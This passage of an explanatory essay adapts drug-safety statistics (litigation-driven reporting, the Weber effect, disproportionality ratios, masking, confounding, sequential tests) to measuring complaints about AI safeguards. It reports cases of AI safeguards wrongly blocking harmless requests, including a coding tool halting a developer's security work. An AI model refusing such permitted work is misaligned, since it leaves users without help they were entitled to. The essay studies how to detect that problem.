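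Reports can surge for reasons unrelated to events or publicity. In one quarter, the FDA received 26,000 old reports about varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, because they had not originally gone through the proper channel. Anyone who plotted the reports by date of arrival would have seen what looked like a sudden rise in adverse events.

### Lawsuits and campaigns

Lawyers can raise the number of adverse event reports by filing them for clients, or by running advertisements that prompt patients and doctors to file their own. Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, looked for the effect of advertising in 412,901 reports about 28 groups of drugs. Over one year, law firms and their agents broadcast about 53,000 national television advertisements seeking people injured by drugs or medical devices. They found no significant link between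 the number of advertisements and the number of reports in the following weeks. Reports rose by about 19% in the week after an FDA safety action and about 9% in the week after media coverage, and they also rose with Google searches for the drug.

Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, a blog post openly hostile to plaintiffs' lawyers, objects that the study looked for reports too soon after the advertising. An advertisement asks people to call a law firm, which then takes months to interview them, sign them up and file reports. The study's data on testosterone support this objection. Lawyers filed 68% of the testosterone reports, compared with a median of 0.6% across the drugs studied, and many arrived in bursts months after the advertising peaked.

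The objection is persuasive for reports that lawyers file. It is weaker against the finding about patients who see an advertisement and report on their own, but that finding is imprecise too. In the monthly data, the margin of error for the effect of doubling advertising runs from a 4% fall in reports to a 15% rise.

Pioglitazone shows how hard it is to separate the effect of lawsuits on reporting from the effect of harm. More than 10,000 people sued over bladder cancer, and the cases settled for $2.4 billion, yet only two reports in the year after the advisory were marked as connected with litigation. Advertising may have prompted many of the others. But Moore and colleagues point out that lawyers could bring so many cases only because they found so many patients with credible evidence of injury, so mass lawsuits may also be a sign of widespread harm.

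Reports from lawsuits can also hide a drug's other problems, because each report about one injury lowers every other injury's share of the total. In *Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting*, Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2019) found no serious distortion of known signals for two drugs that were the subject of major lawsuits over other injuries. Two FDA officials, Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan, replied with an analysis of the whole database, which Brennan (2019) describes in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*. They found that about 4% of some 209,000 statistical signals appeared only after reports connected with litigation were removed. Such reports made up 65% of the total for metoclopramide, a stomach drug.

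The two results are compatible. Lawyers' reports reduced the disproportionality of muscle breakdown with atorvastatin from 18.0 to 15.4, still far above the signal threshold of about 1, but a weak, new signal can disappear. The officials added that advocacy groups and industry-sponsored programs can also distort signals. An AI company that ranks topics by their share of complaints has the same weakness, since a campaign about refused fiction could push nurses' complaints off the list.

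More recently, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, examined reports linking the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil to the death of bone tissue. The disproportionality was 158 across all US reports, but lawyers had filed 84.5% of the cases. It was 6.3 among US reports from health professionals alone, 6.2 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, both of which contain fewer solicited reports. Litigation had therefore inflated the US figure about 25-fold, but an association remained after Qi and colleagues removed its influence. An AI company could likewise split reports by who sent them, and compare places that the publicity did and didn't reach.

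### Do reports peak early in a product's life?

A new drug gets extra attention even without a scandal. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber studied seven anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain and found that reports of adverse reactions peaked at the end of the second year after approval and then declined. Textbooks still cite this as the Weber effect. British guidelines then told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may account for some of the peak. Weber also found that the decline came from mild and trivial reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant, a qualification that later writers often omit.

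Modern data rarely show Weber's curve. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) followed 62 drugs approved in the US between 2006 and 2010 and found that reports typically rose for about nine months, then leveled off. *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017) did not find the full pattern in any of 15 cancer drugs. *Diverging Safety Signals* examined European data on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy and found that reports for one did peak at the end of its second year.

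Most of these studies count reports without adjusting for how much the drug is used. If more patients take a drug each year and the number of reports stays level, the reporting rate is falling. Arora and colleagues used revenue and prices to estimate roughly how many reports there were per thousand units sold for seven of their drugs. The rate fell in the second year for five of them. They count this as evidence against the Weber effect because there was no second-year peak, but it fits the broader idea that people report most readily while a product is new.

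An early peak in reports can also reflect a real peak in reactions. In Japan, the maker of the arthritis drug iguratimod had to monitor every patient, so the number of recorded reactions depended much less on doctors' willingness to report them. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* reports that reactions were still most frequent just after launch and declined as the company introduced safety measures.

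### What to expect when a new AI model is launched

These findings suggest how complaints may change after a launch, although nobody has measured this for AI safeguards. A new model can reach millions of people within days, so any early rise in complaints should take days or weeks rather than three quarters. Complaints per blocked request should then fall as users get used to the refusals, learn to rephrase their requests, or stop using the model. If Weber's qualification also applies here, complaints about trivial refusals will fade first, and those about serious ones will persist.

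A drop in complaints a month after launch is therefore poor evidence that the safeguard has improved. The company should compare a new model's first month with the first month of the model it replaced, rather than the last, though even that comparison fails if one launch got much more publicity. Some early complaints will also be about real defects that the company then fixes, as may have happened with iguratimod.

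### A test that an AI company could run

A company can measure stimulated reporting because it knows how many requests it blocked. Suppose a post about absurd refusals goes viral and the company leaves the classifier unchanged for a few weeks. If B is the number of blocked requests, h the share of them that were harmless and r the share of harmlessly blocked users who complain, the number of justified complaints is

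C = B × h × r.

Complaints per blocked request, C/B, therefore equal h × r. If h stays the same, any change in C/B comes from a change in the reporting rate, r. But h may change even if the classifier doesn't, because curious readers will paste the prompt from the post into the model to see it refuse. To check whether h changed, the company should have reviewers judge random samples of blocked requests from before and after the post.

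Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company blocked 40,000 requests in the week before the post and received 80 justified complaints, then blocked 50,000 in the week after and received 400. Reviewers find that 60% of the earlier blocks and 75% of the later ones were harmless. Complaints rose fivefold, but blocked requests and the harmless share each rose 1.25-fold, so the reporting rate (complaints per harmless block) rose 3.2-fold. Allowing only for chance variation in the two complaint counts, that rise could be anywhere between about 2.5-fold and 4.1-fold. With 4 complaints before the post and 20 after it, the range would be so wide that the test could hardly show anything.

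The company would also need to know how much the rate varies without publicity. It could repeat the calculation around sham dates in quiet weeks, as long as the weeks after a sham date aren't also part of the baseline for the real one. It could also use complaints about a safeguard that the post didn't mention as a comparison. If publicity spills over to that safeguard, as it seems to have done from cerivastatin to other statins, the comparison will understate the effect.

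Finally, the company should record when each block happened as well as when the complaint arrived. If a complaint made after the post is about a block from before it, the complaint is like the five late pergolide reports in that it reveals an old error. The company should use it to review the classifier but not count it as a new error.

No AI company seems to have published such a test. The Reddit study by Dai and colleagues recorded the surge of complaints after GPT-5's release, but it had no data on refusals or use, so it could not calculate a complaint rate. A launch is also a poor time for the test. During the outcry over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, the model and its safeguards were new, so there was no earlier period with the same classifier to compare. A viral post about a safeguard that has been unchanged for months would be a much better opportunity, provided the company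 waits a few weeks before adjusting it.

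## Statistical screening of report databases

A before-and-after test needs a date and a suspicion about a particular safeguard. A company with 10,000 new complaints often has neither, so it must first decide which complaints to investigate. Drug-safety agencies have the same problem on a larger scale. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected reactions to medicines, held almost 40 million reports at the end of 2024.

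Agencies screen such databases by disproportionality analysis, which compares shares as the before-and-after studies do, but for every combination of drug and event. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to the 1970s and its routine use to the late 1990s. A combination that passes the chosen threshold is called a "signal of disproportionate reporting". The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* distinguishes this from an actual signal, which also requires someone to read the reports and find them plausible.

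### The two-by-two table

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sorts its 10,000 complaints by subject and by what they allege:

| | Wrongful block | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | a = 300 | b = 700 | 1,000 |
| Other subjects | c = 900 | d = 8,100 | 9,000 |

In a drug database, the rows would be one drug and all other drugs, and the columns one event and all other events.

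The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of blocks in the two rows:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 30% / 10% = 3.0.

Comparing shares instead of counts cancels out general differences in how readily people complain. If people who ask about biology became twice as likely to complain about everything, the first row would change to 600 and 1,400, and the PRR would still be 3.0. But if they became more likely to complain about blocks but not about anything else, the PRR would rise.

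The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds of 300 to 700 with the odds of 900 to 8,100:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = 3.9.

The two ratios are almost equal when the event is rare. Here blocks are common, so the ROR is noticeably higher. Swapping the rows and columns changes the PRR but not the ROR. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) defines the PRR with the rows and columns swapped. Here, that would mean dividing biology's share of block complaints by its share of all other complaints, which gives 3.1.

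The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)].

In the example, the interval around the ROR runs from 3.3 to 4.5. The smallest count in the table affects its width the most. If every number in the table were a hundred times smaller, the ROR would still be 3.9, but the interval would run from 0.8 to 17.6, and the company could not rule out chance.

A third measure starts from the number of reports to expect if subject and allegation were unrelated. Blocks make up 12% of all complaints, so the company would expect 12% of the 1,000 biology complaints, or 120, to allege a block. In symbols, with N for the total number of complaints,

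E = (a + b) × (a + c) / N.

The company received 300 reports, 2.5 times the expected number. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, here 1.3. An IC of 0 means the observed and expected counts are equal, and each one-point increase means the ratio doubles.

### Small counts and shrinkage

Suppose only one of the 10,000 complaints is about beekeeping, and it alleges a wrongful block. The expected count is 0.12, so the observed count is 8.3 times as high. Beekeeping would rank far above biology because of one person. A company that sorts complaints into thousands of subjects will have many such flukes. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) describes this instability as the main weakness of the plain ratio.

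Statisticians deal with it by shrinkage, which pulls each ratio toward 1, and pulls harder when there are fewer reports. A common version of the IC adds one half to both counts:

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)].

With shrinkage, biology's ratio stays at about 2.5 (300.5/120.5), while beekeeping's falls from 8.3 to 2.4 (1.5/0.62). Both now have an IC of about 1.3, so shrinkage alone has not separated a strong pattern from a fluke. The margins of error differ, however. The lower limit of the 95% interval for the IC is about 1.15 for biology and about −2.5 for beekeeping. Agencies therefore screen on this lower limit, called IC025.

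The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) uses the same idea but bases the strength of the pull on the whole database. Its algorithm examines the ratios of all combinations and estimates how much the underlying ratios vary. If almost all of them are close to 1, a single beekeeping complaint is probably a fluke and its score drops sharply. If large ratios are common, the score drops less. Agencies use the lower limit, called EB05, for screening.

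Papers that apply the EBGM sometimes give a formula for it that leaves out shrinkage, which is its main purpose. *Safety assessment of laronidase*, a study of an enzyme treatment, gives the formula as the plain ratio of observed to expected reports.

### Thresholds

These are the usual conditions for a signal of disproportionate reporting:

| Measure | Usual threshold | Biology complaints |
|---|---|---|
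| PRR | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4 | 3.0, with 300 reports and a chi-square of 341 |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 reports | 3.3 |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 1.15 |
| EBGM | EB05 of at least 2 | About 2.3 |

Chi-square measures how hard the difference is to explain by chance. A value of 4 or more would occur by chance about 1 time in 20. The biology complaints pass every test easily, but the beekeeping complaint fails because it is only one report.

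The thresholds are conventions that researchers vary. A study of an anesthetic, *Pharmacovigilance analysis of central nervous system adverse events associated with sevoflurane*, accepted any EB05 above 1, half the usual value. The thresholds also don't correct for the number of comparisons. A company that checks 100 subjects against 20 kinds of complaint makes 2,000 comparisons. If none of the subjects had a real problem, the lower 95% limit would still pass the threshold by chance in about 2.5% of the comparisons, giving up to 50 false signals.

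Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but real problems are found later or missed. The safeguard itself involves the same trade-off. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a real but modest risk might never reach the higher ratio. It also notes that the threshold affects performance much more than the choice between the PRR, the IC and similar measures.

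### Tests against known drug effects

*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested the ROR and the IC on 399 pairs of drugs and injuries in VigiBase. Earlier researchers had classified 165 of the pairs as real effects and 234 as false. The injuries were heart attacks, stomach bleeding, and acute damage to the liver or kidneys.

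In the basic analysis, the ROR missed 59 of the 165 real effects (36%) and flagged 17 of the 234 false ones (7%). The IC missed 60 and flagged 16. The two measures performed almost the same in this test, although the laronidase study combined several measures on the grounds that the ROR is more sensitive and the IC produces fewer false alarms.

About 86% of the flagged pairs in this test were real, but that share was high partly because 41% of all the pairs tested were real. In routine screening, most combinations of a drug and an event have no causal link. If 1 in 100 pairs were real and the error rates stayed the same, including the 7% false-alarm rate, only about 8% of the flagged pairs would be real. A company that screened thousands of combinations of subjects and complaints would have the same problem.

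Khouri and colleagues repeated the analysis in six other reasonable ways. When they also counted drugs the patient was taking but nobody suspected, they missed only 40 real effects but flagged 88 false ones. When they used only reports from a drug's first five years on the market, they flagged only 8 false effects but missed 99 real ones. About 60% of the pairs produced a signal in some analyses but not in others.

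This is a serious problem for a company with an interest in the answer. Without falsifying anything, staff could try several analyses and present one that suits them, choosing one that finds a signal if they want to loosen the biology safeguard or one that doesn't if they want to leave it alone. Khouri and colleagues recommend publishing the plan in advance and reporting a set of analyses. The set also helps distinguish real effects from false ones, since real effects typically produced a signal in five of the seven analyses and false ones in none.

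Known effects may be easier to find than unknown ones, because doctors report what they have already heard about. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) partly avoids this problem by testing whether the PRR would have found side effects before regulators did. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 191 products had 405 important reactions added to their official descriptions. The PRR flagged 217 of them (54%) earlier than the usual methods, by an average of 2.45 years. It flagged 79 later and did not flag the other 109 during the study.

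Someone would have had to assess 1,561 flags, or about seven for each early warning. An early flag also might not have led to an early decision, because regulators might have found the first few reports unconvincing. The agency concluded that screening should supplement the older methods rather than replace them.

### Publicity and masking

Publicity can raise a ratio without any change in the safeguard. Suppose a news story about refused biology questions brings in 300 more block complaints about biology, while the classifier stays the same. Blocks then make up 600 of 1,300 biology complaints, or 46%, and the PRR rises from 3.0 to 4.6. In an extreme case from 1999, after a fraudulent paper had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, VigiBase received 42 reports of autism with the vaccine, against 0.4 expected.

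Publicity about another subject can have the opposite effect and hide a signal. Suppose that a coding problem goes viral instead and brings in 4,000 complaints about blocked programming requests. In biology, 300 of 1,000 complaints still allege a block, but 4,900 of the 13,000 complaints about other subjects (38%) now do as well. The PRR for biology falls to 0.8 and the IC becomes negative, so biology looks like a subject with unusually few blocks.

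Drug-safety researchers call this masking. Muscle breakdown is a well-known effect of statins, which account for 43% of muscle-breakdown reports in VigiBase. These reports raise the expected count for every other drug. In 2003 the database held 15 reports of muscle breakdown with the antidepressant venlafaxine, against 23 expected, and no signal appeared until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the expected count for 2003 fell to 6 and the signal appeared seven years earlier.

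The company could likewise remove the coding complaints and get back to 3.0, but only if someone thought to check which subject dominated the block complaints.

### Confounding

A ratio can also be high because the people in one row differ from those in the other. VigiBase has 36 reports of stunted growth with the polio vaccine, against 11 expected. But the vaccine goes mostly to small children, who are also the most likely to be diagnosed with stunted growth. Among children aged 28 days to 2 years, there were 34 reports against 31 expected, a difference well within chance.

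The reason for taking a drug can have the same effect. There were 167 reports of stroke with insulin, against 114 expected. But diabetes itself causes strokes, and among reports that mention diabetes, there were 81 reports of stroke with insulin, against 166 expected.

In the biology example, suppose that the company uses a stricter classifier for school accounts, whatever the subject. Schools send half of the biology complaints but only a tenth of the others:

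| Complaints that allege a block | Biology | Other subjects | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| School accounts | 275 of 500 (55%) | 495 of 900 (55%) | 1.0 |
| All other accounts | 25 of 500 (5%) | 405 of 8,100 (5%) | 1.0 |
| Total | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 3.0 |

The classifier for schools may well be too strict, but it has no special problem with biology, so retraining it on biology questions would waste the company's time.

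Confounding can also hide a problem. Doctors prescribe finasteride mainly to men, who rarely get breast cancer. Across all of VigiBase, the 59 reports of breast cancer with finasteride were not significantly more than the 47 expected. Among men, there were 47 reports when only 1 was expected. Similarly, a classifier that wrongly blocks medical questions in Portuguese might look normal in a table that combines all languages.

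The obvious remedy is to repeat the analysis within subgroups, and the European Medicines Agency found that this works better than combining the subgroups into one adjusted figure, at least in large databases. But the wrong subgroup can introduce a new error. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with it, against 152 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only the serious reports, the signal disappeared, with 261 reports against 291 expected. Patients on pembrolizumab are so frail that their reports often count as serious whatever the event. With other drugs, a report is more likely to be serious because of an event like heart failure, so keeping only serious reports raised the share of heart failure more among those drugs.

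A company could easily make this mistake by analyzing only the complaints that its support staff escalated. Suppose they escalate every complaint that concerns biology or alleges a block, plus a tenth of the rest. All 1,000 biology complaints remain, but the 8,100 complaints that neither concern biology nor allege a block shrink to 810. Blocks then make up 53% of the complaints about other subjects, and the PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.6, which hides the pattern.

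### Misfiled and repeated reports

The strongest association that Fusaroli and colleagues describe is an artifact. VigiBase has 1,707 reports that link the drug lanadelumab to hereditary angioedema, a genetic swelling disorder, when only 0.6 were expected. Doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for that disorder, so people probably recorded the reason for the treatment as its side effect. *The Importance of Reverse Translation for Preclinical Off-Target Mitigation*, by Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues, reports this mistake in about 5% of reports in the US database.

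Complaint forms can produce a similar artifact. Someone who complains about a blocked biology question usually quotes it, so staff can see the subject. Someone whose app crashed during a biology question may mention only the crash, and staff will file the complaint under other subjects. If staff misfiled 2,000 of the 9,000 complaints in the second row this way, the correct shares are 300 of 3,000 (10%) and 900 of 7,000 (13%), and the PRR is 0.8 instead of 3.0.

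Splitting reports of the same drug or problem among several names weakens a real signal. The US database used 378 names for the antidepressant fluoxetine. Maciejewski and colleagues found 4 reports of sexual dysfunction, a known side effect, under the brand name Prozac alone, and no significant association. When they combined all the names, they found 87 reports, 6.7 times the expected number. Reports of over-refusal are prone to the same problem, because users may describe it as a refusal, a watered-down answer or a switch to a worse model. Categories that are too broad can also hide a signal. The psoriasis drug efalizumab showed no signal for nerve damage in general, but it did for two specific nerve disorders.

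Repeated reports make a pattern look stronger and more certain than it is. Many repeats are updated versions of earlier reports. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21.6 million US records and removed 3.4 million (16%), mostly by keeping only the latest version of each case. Other repeats are harder to spot because they have separate case numbers. Maciejewski and colleagues found that almost 1% of reports matched another in drug, reaction, date, age and sex.

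Reports about different people can also come from a single source. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, for the cancer drug docetaxel, when 101 were expected. Of these 886 reports, 95% list the same seven complaints, including hair loss, pain and emotional distress. Only six other reports in the database have that combination, so the cluster probably came from a lawsuit. Without the cluster, 67 reports remain, fewer than the 97 expected.

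The formulas treat all reports as independent, but complaints may be even less independent than the reports the formulas were designed for. In the study of AI scribes, one sleep specialist appears to have written 67 safety comments. If the 300 complaints about biology blocks came from 30 people who each wrote ten times, counting people instead of messages would reduce the PRR to 0.4, assuming nobody else wrote twice. A company can make that correction using account records. A campaign in which 300 different people paste the same text is harder to judge, because each of them may really have been blocked.

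The formulas also give a vague report the same weight as a convincing one. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight, fewer than the 37 expected. Even so, the WHO's monitoring center identified a signal in 2009 from 16 reports. In four of them, the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient took it again. A company can perform the equivalent test almost for free by sending the blocked request to the same version of the classifier again. If the classifier repeatedly blocks a harmless question, one complaint is enough to prove the error, whatever the ratio of actual to expected complaints.

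### Why a ratio is not a risk

The table contains only complaints. It leaves out blocked requests that nobody reported and requests that went through, so a PRR of 3.0 does not mean that the safeguard is three times as likely to block a biology question by mistake. A change in any kind of complaint can also alter the ratio. Suppose the company fixes a fault that made the model invent biology references, and 500 of the 700 biology complaints that are not about blocks disappear. Blocks now make up 300 of the remaining 500 biology complaints, so the PRR doubles to 6.0 even though the safeguard has not changed.

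Even specialists sometimes confuse how often an event is reported with how often it occurs. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* says a ratio of 1,000 means that an event "occurred 1,000 times more frequently" with the drug than expected. The ratio shows only that people reported the event with the drug 1,000 times more often than expected.

For drug effects that are already known, researchers have found a correlation between the disproportionality ratio and the relative risk measured in proper studies, although *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes the correlation as weak. This supports using the ratio to decide what to look at first, but not to rank two drugs, or two safeguards, by how dangerous they are.

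### The READUS-PV guideline

Disproportionality analyses are easy to run on public data, and the number published rose from 40 in 2017 to 180 in 2021. Almost three quarters contained some form of spin, such as claiming that a drug caused an injury. *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and explains READUS-PV, a 14-item guideline for publishing such analyses.

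The guideline requires authors to explain why this kind of analysis can answer their question. They must name the database and the date of extraction, explain how they removed duplicates, justify how they grouped drugs and events, and state the measure, threshold and comparison group. The results should include the counts in the two-by-two table, the expected number, the confidence intervals, every additional analysis and any review of individual cases. Authors must acknowledge that disproportionality alone can't prove a cause or measure how often something happens, and they should not base recommendations on it alone. They must disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and say whether the data and code are available.

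An AI company could adopt most of this guideline unchanged. If it announced that complaints had led it to relax its biology classifier, outsiders would want to know how it defined biology, how many people had complained, what other comparisons it had made and whether the complainants were paying customers. The guideline does not cover the last question, but a company has an obvious conflict of interest when it weighs complaints from people who pay it.

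It is less clear how much such rules improve the conclusions. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* argues that nobody has shown READUS-PV to reduce false positives. An analysis can meet all 14 READUS-PV requirements and still be wrong, although readers would have a better chance of seeing why.

### What changes when the denominator is known

Drug agencies compare reports with other reports largely because they lack reliable denominators, and combining reports with sales figures can add errors of its own. An AI company can count its requests and calculate actual rates. Suppose it handled 100 million requests in the period of the example:

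| | Biology | Other subjects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2 million | 98 million | |
| Blocked requests | 60,000 | 90,000 | |
| Complaints about blocks | 300 | 900 | |
| Blocks as a share of complaints | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Blocked requests per 1,000 requests | 30 | 0.9 | 33 |
| Complaints about blocks per million requests | 150 | 9 | 16 |
| Complaints about blocks per 1,000 blocked requests | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

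The block and complaint rates are more informative than the PRR of 3.0, which made biology look like the subject where the classifier performs worst. A biology question is 33 times as likely to be blocked as a question on another subject, and 16 times as likely to lead to a complaint about a block. Each biology block therefore leads to about half as many complaints as a block elsewhere. Either the biology blocks are more often correct, or people who are wrongly blocked there are less willing to complain, perhaps because they fear looking suspicious. Reviewers could find out which explanation is right by checking a random sample of blocked requests.

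Unlike these rates, however, disproportionality cancels out a general readiness to complain. If biology users complain twice as much about everything, their complaints per blocked request double while the PRR stays at 3.0. The company should therefore calculate both. It may only be able to calculate the PRR, though, because rates by subject require sorting all its traffic by subject, and privacy commitments to some customers may prevent that.

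Screening is harder for AI than for drugs, partly because a company may replace a classifier within weeks. A drug stays the same for decades, so agencies can add up reports over years. Suppose a company fixes its biology classifier after the first 10,000 complaints, and in the next month only 100 of 800 biology complaints allege a block, while other subjects again produce 900 of 9,000. The PRR for the new month is 1.25, but the PRR for both months together is 2.2. A company that looked at the cumulative figure would think that most of the problem remained. It should keep a separate table for each version of the classifier, even though the counts will be smaller and the margins of error wider.

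The comparison group changes too. If the company launches an image generator with a strict filter, complaints about blocked images will enter the second row and lower the PRR for biology, just as the coding complaints did. The European Medicines Agency advises organizations to test a screening method on their own database and retest it as the mix of products changes. For an AI company, that could mean retesting after every major launch.

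AI companies have no shared vocabulary for complaints. Drug agencies code events in a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, which lets them combine reports from many countries and choose between narrow and broad terms. One AI company may count watered-down answers as refusals while another doesn't, so their ratios can't be compared.

Nobody seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI complaints or incidents. The closest work is *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which tests whether a group of people makes up a larger share of reports than of the population. Most other work only counts reports. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reported AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. The database collects media reports, so the rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

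The existing collections would be poorly suited to disproportionality analysis. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that people classify incidents by hand and inconsistently, and that some entries may not be AI incidents, depending on the definition. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 adverse event reports to 823 FDA-cleared devices. The vast majority concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood sugar. A ratio for any other device would mostly compare it with those two, and a fault common to all three could easily go unnoticed.

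## A model of when reports reveal real differences in harm

In November 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find easy security improvements in a product they were building. It found one before a safeguard stopped the work. The angry blog post that followed, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), received more than 500 points on the programmers' forum Hacker News. In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), KIberblick took the response as a sign that others shared the developer's frustration. Three months earlier, Bianco had complained in *The safety penalty* (2026), on the blog of Cisco's security researchers, that restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack.

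Safeguards may block people who do security work more often than they block other users. But these people may also be readier to complain, and neither a single complaint nor 500 points on a forum full of programmers can show which explanation is right. As Dai and colleagues argue in their wider proposal for public reporting, some problems become visible only when someone combines the reports.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht describe a test for whether a group sends more than its share of reports, and prove when such an excess means the group also suffers more harm.

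### The test and its proof

The company chooses its groups in advance and finds out each group's share of users. It then picks a factor, β, and flags any group whose share of reports is more than β times its share of users. If a group makes up 8% of users and β is 1.75, the company flags it once its true share of reports is clearly above 14%. This test compares reports with the people who could have sent one, whereas the ratios used in drug safety compare reports with other reports.

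To estimate harm from reports, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. Unlike a reporting rate, it includes mistaken reports. Suppose a safeguard wrongly blocks 1,000 people, 50 of them complain, and 30 other people complain about correct blocks. The reporting rate is 5%, but ρ is 8%.

The proof starts from a simple identity. For any set of people,

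reports per person = harms per person × reports per harm.

Now divide the identity for the group by the same identity for all users. On the left, reports per member divided by reports per user equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. On the right, harms per member divided by harms per user is the group's relative risk, RR. What remains is the group's report-to-incidence ratio, ρ_G, divided by the ratio for all users:

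share of reports / share of users = RR × (ρ_G / ρ).

If the left side is at least β, and the group over-reports by at most a factor b, so that ρ_G / ρ ≤ b, then

RR ≥ β / b.

In the researchers' example, no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above the average, so b is 1.25. A group with 1.75 times its share of reports then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

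The researchers also give a formula for the absolute rate of harm. If harmed members of the group send t times as many reports as the average user, and unharmed members f times as many, the rate is at least (β − f)/(t − f). With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group has suffered harm. This result depends on the low value of t. When harm is rare, most users have nothing to report, so t is very large. If 1 user in 1,000 suffers harm and only those users report, t is about 1,000 and f is 0, and the same β gives a rate of only 0.15%.

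### Checking reports as they arrive

A company reads complaints as they come in and wants to act once a pattern is clear. Repeating an ordinary statistical test as reports arrive is unreliable, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong, a company that tests all the reports so far at the 5% significance level after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of raising a false alarm. If it keeps testing indefinitely, it is certain to raise one eventually.

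A sequential test stays valid however often anyone looks. The version that did best overall in the researchers' experiments resembles gambling. Imagine someone who starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. If q is the group's share of users and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, each report from the group multiplies the money by

1 + λ(1 − βq),

and every other report multiplies it by

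1 − λβq.

These payoffs make the game fair if the group's true share of reports is exactly βq, and unfavorable if it is lower. In a fair or unfavorable game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most 1 in 10. So the company can check after every report, flag the group when the money reaches $10, and have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

With several groups, the company plays a separate game for each and divides the 10% among them. If it tests 29 groups, the money in any one game must reach $290. Because winnings multiply, the number of reports needed grows much more slowly than the target. Suppose a group makes up 2% of users but sends 10% of reports, and β is 2. With the largest bet, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.96 and every other report multiplies it by 0.96. On average, the money takes about 75 reports to reach $10 and about 300 to reach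 $10,000, the target if the company tested 1,000 groups. The actual method takes somewhat more reports, because the company has to learn how much to bet.

Raising β increases the number of reports needed far more than adding groups does. If β is 4, the group's 10% share of reports is only just above the 8% threshold, and reaching even $10 takes about 900 reports. Small groups also take longer to detect than large ones with the same relative excess.

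The 10% guarantee covers all the groups together for as long as the test runs, but it applies only to their shares of reports. If a group sends more than β times its share of complaints, flagging it is correct, even if its members are just more inclined to complain.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

The researchers first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine injuries, and replayed them in the order they had arrived. They defined 29 groups by age and sex, and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from national figures.

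With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With β at 3, it needed 80 reports to flag the men and 302 to flag the boys. The researchers also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, and in about 80 of those orders the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports.

*SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis* reports that VAERS held only 1,226 suspected cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, a related inflammation, by June 2021. The review gives a rate after the second dose of about 40 cases per million among men under 30 and 4.2 per million among women of that age, so the test identified the right group.

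But the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that early case studies could have raised the suspicion at the time. This is plausible, since Undark (2025) reports that doctors in Israel were the first to detect the risk. The test would then have helped show who was most at risk, but it would not have revealed the problem in the first place.

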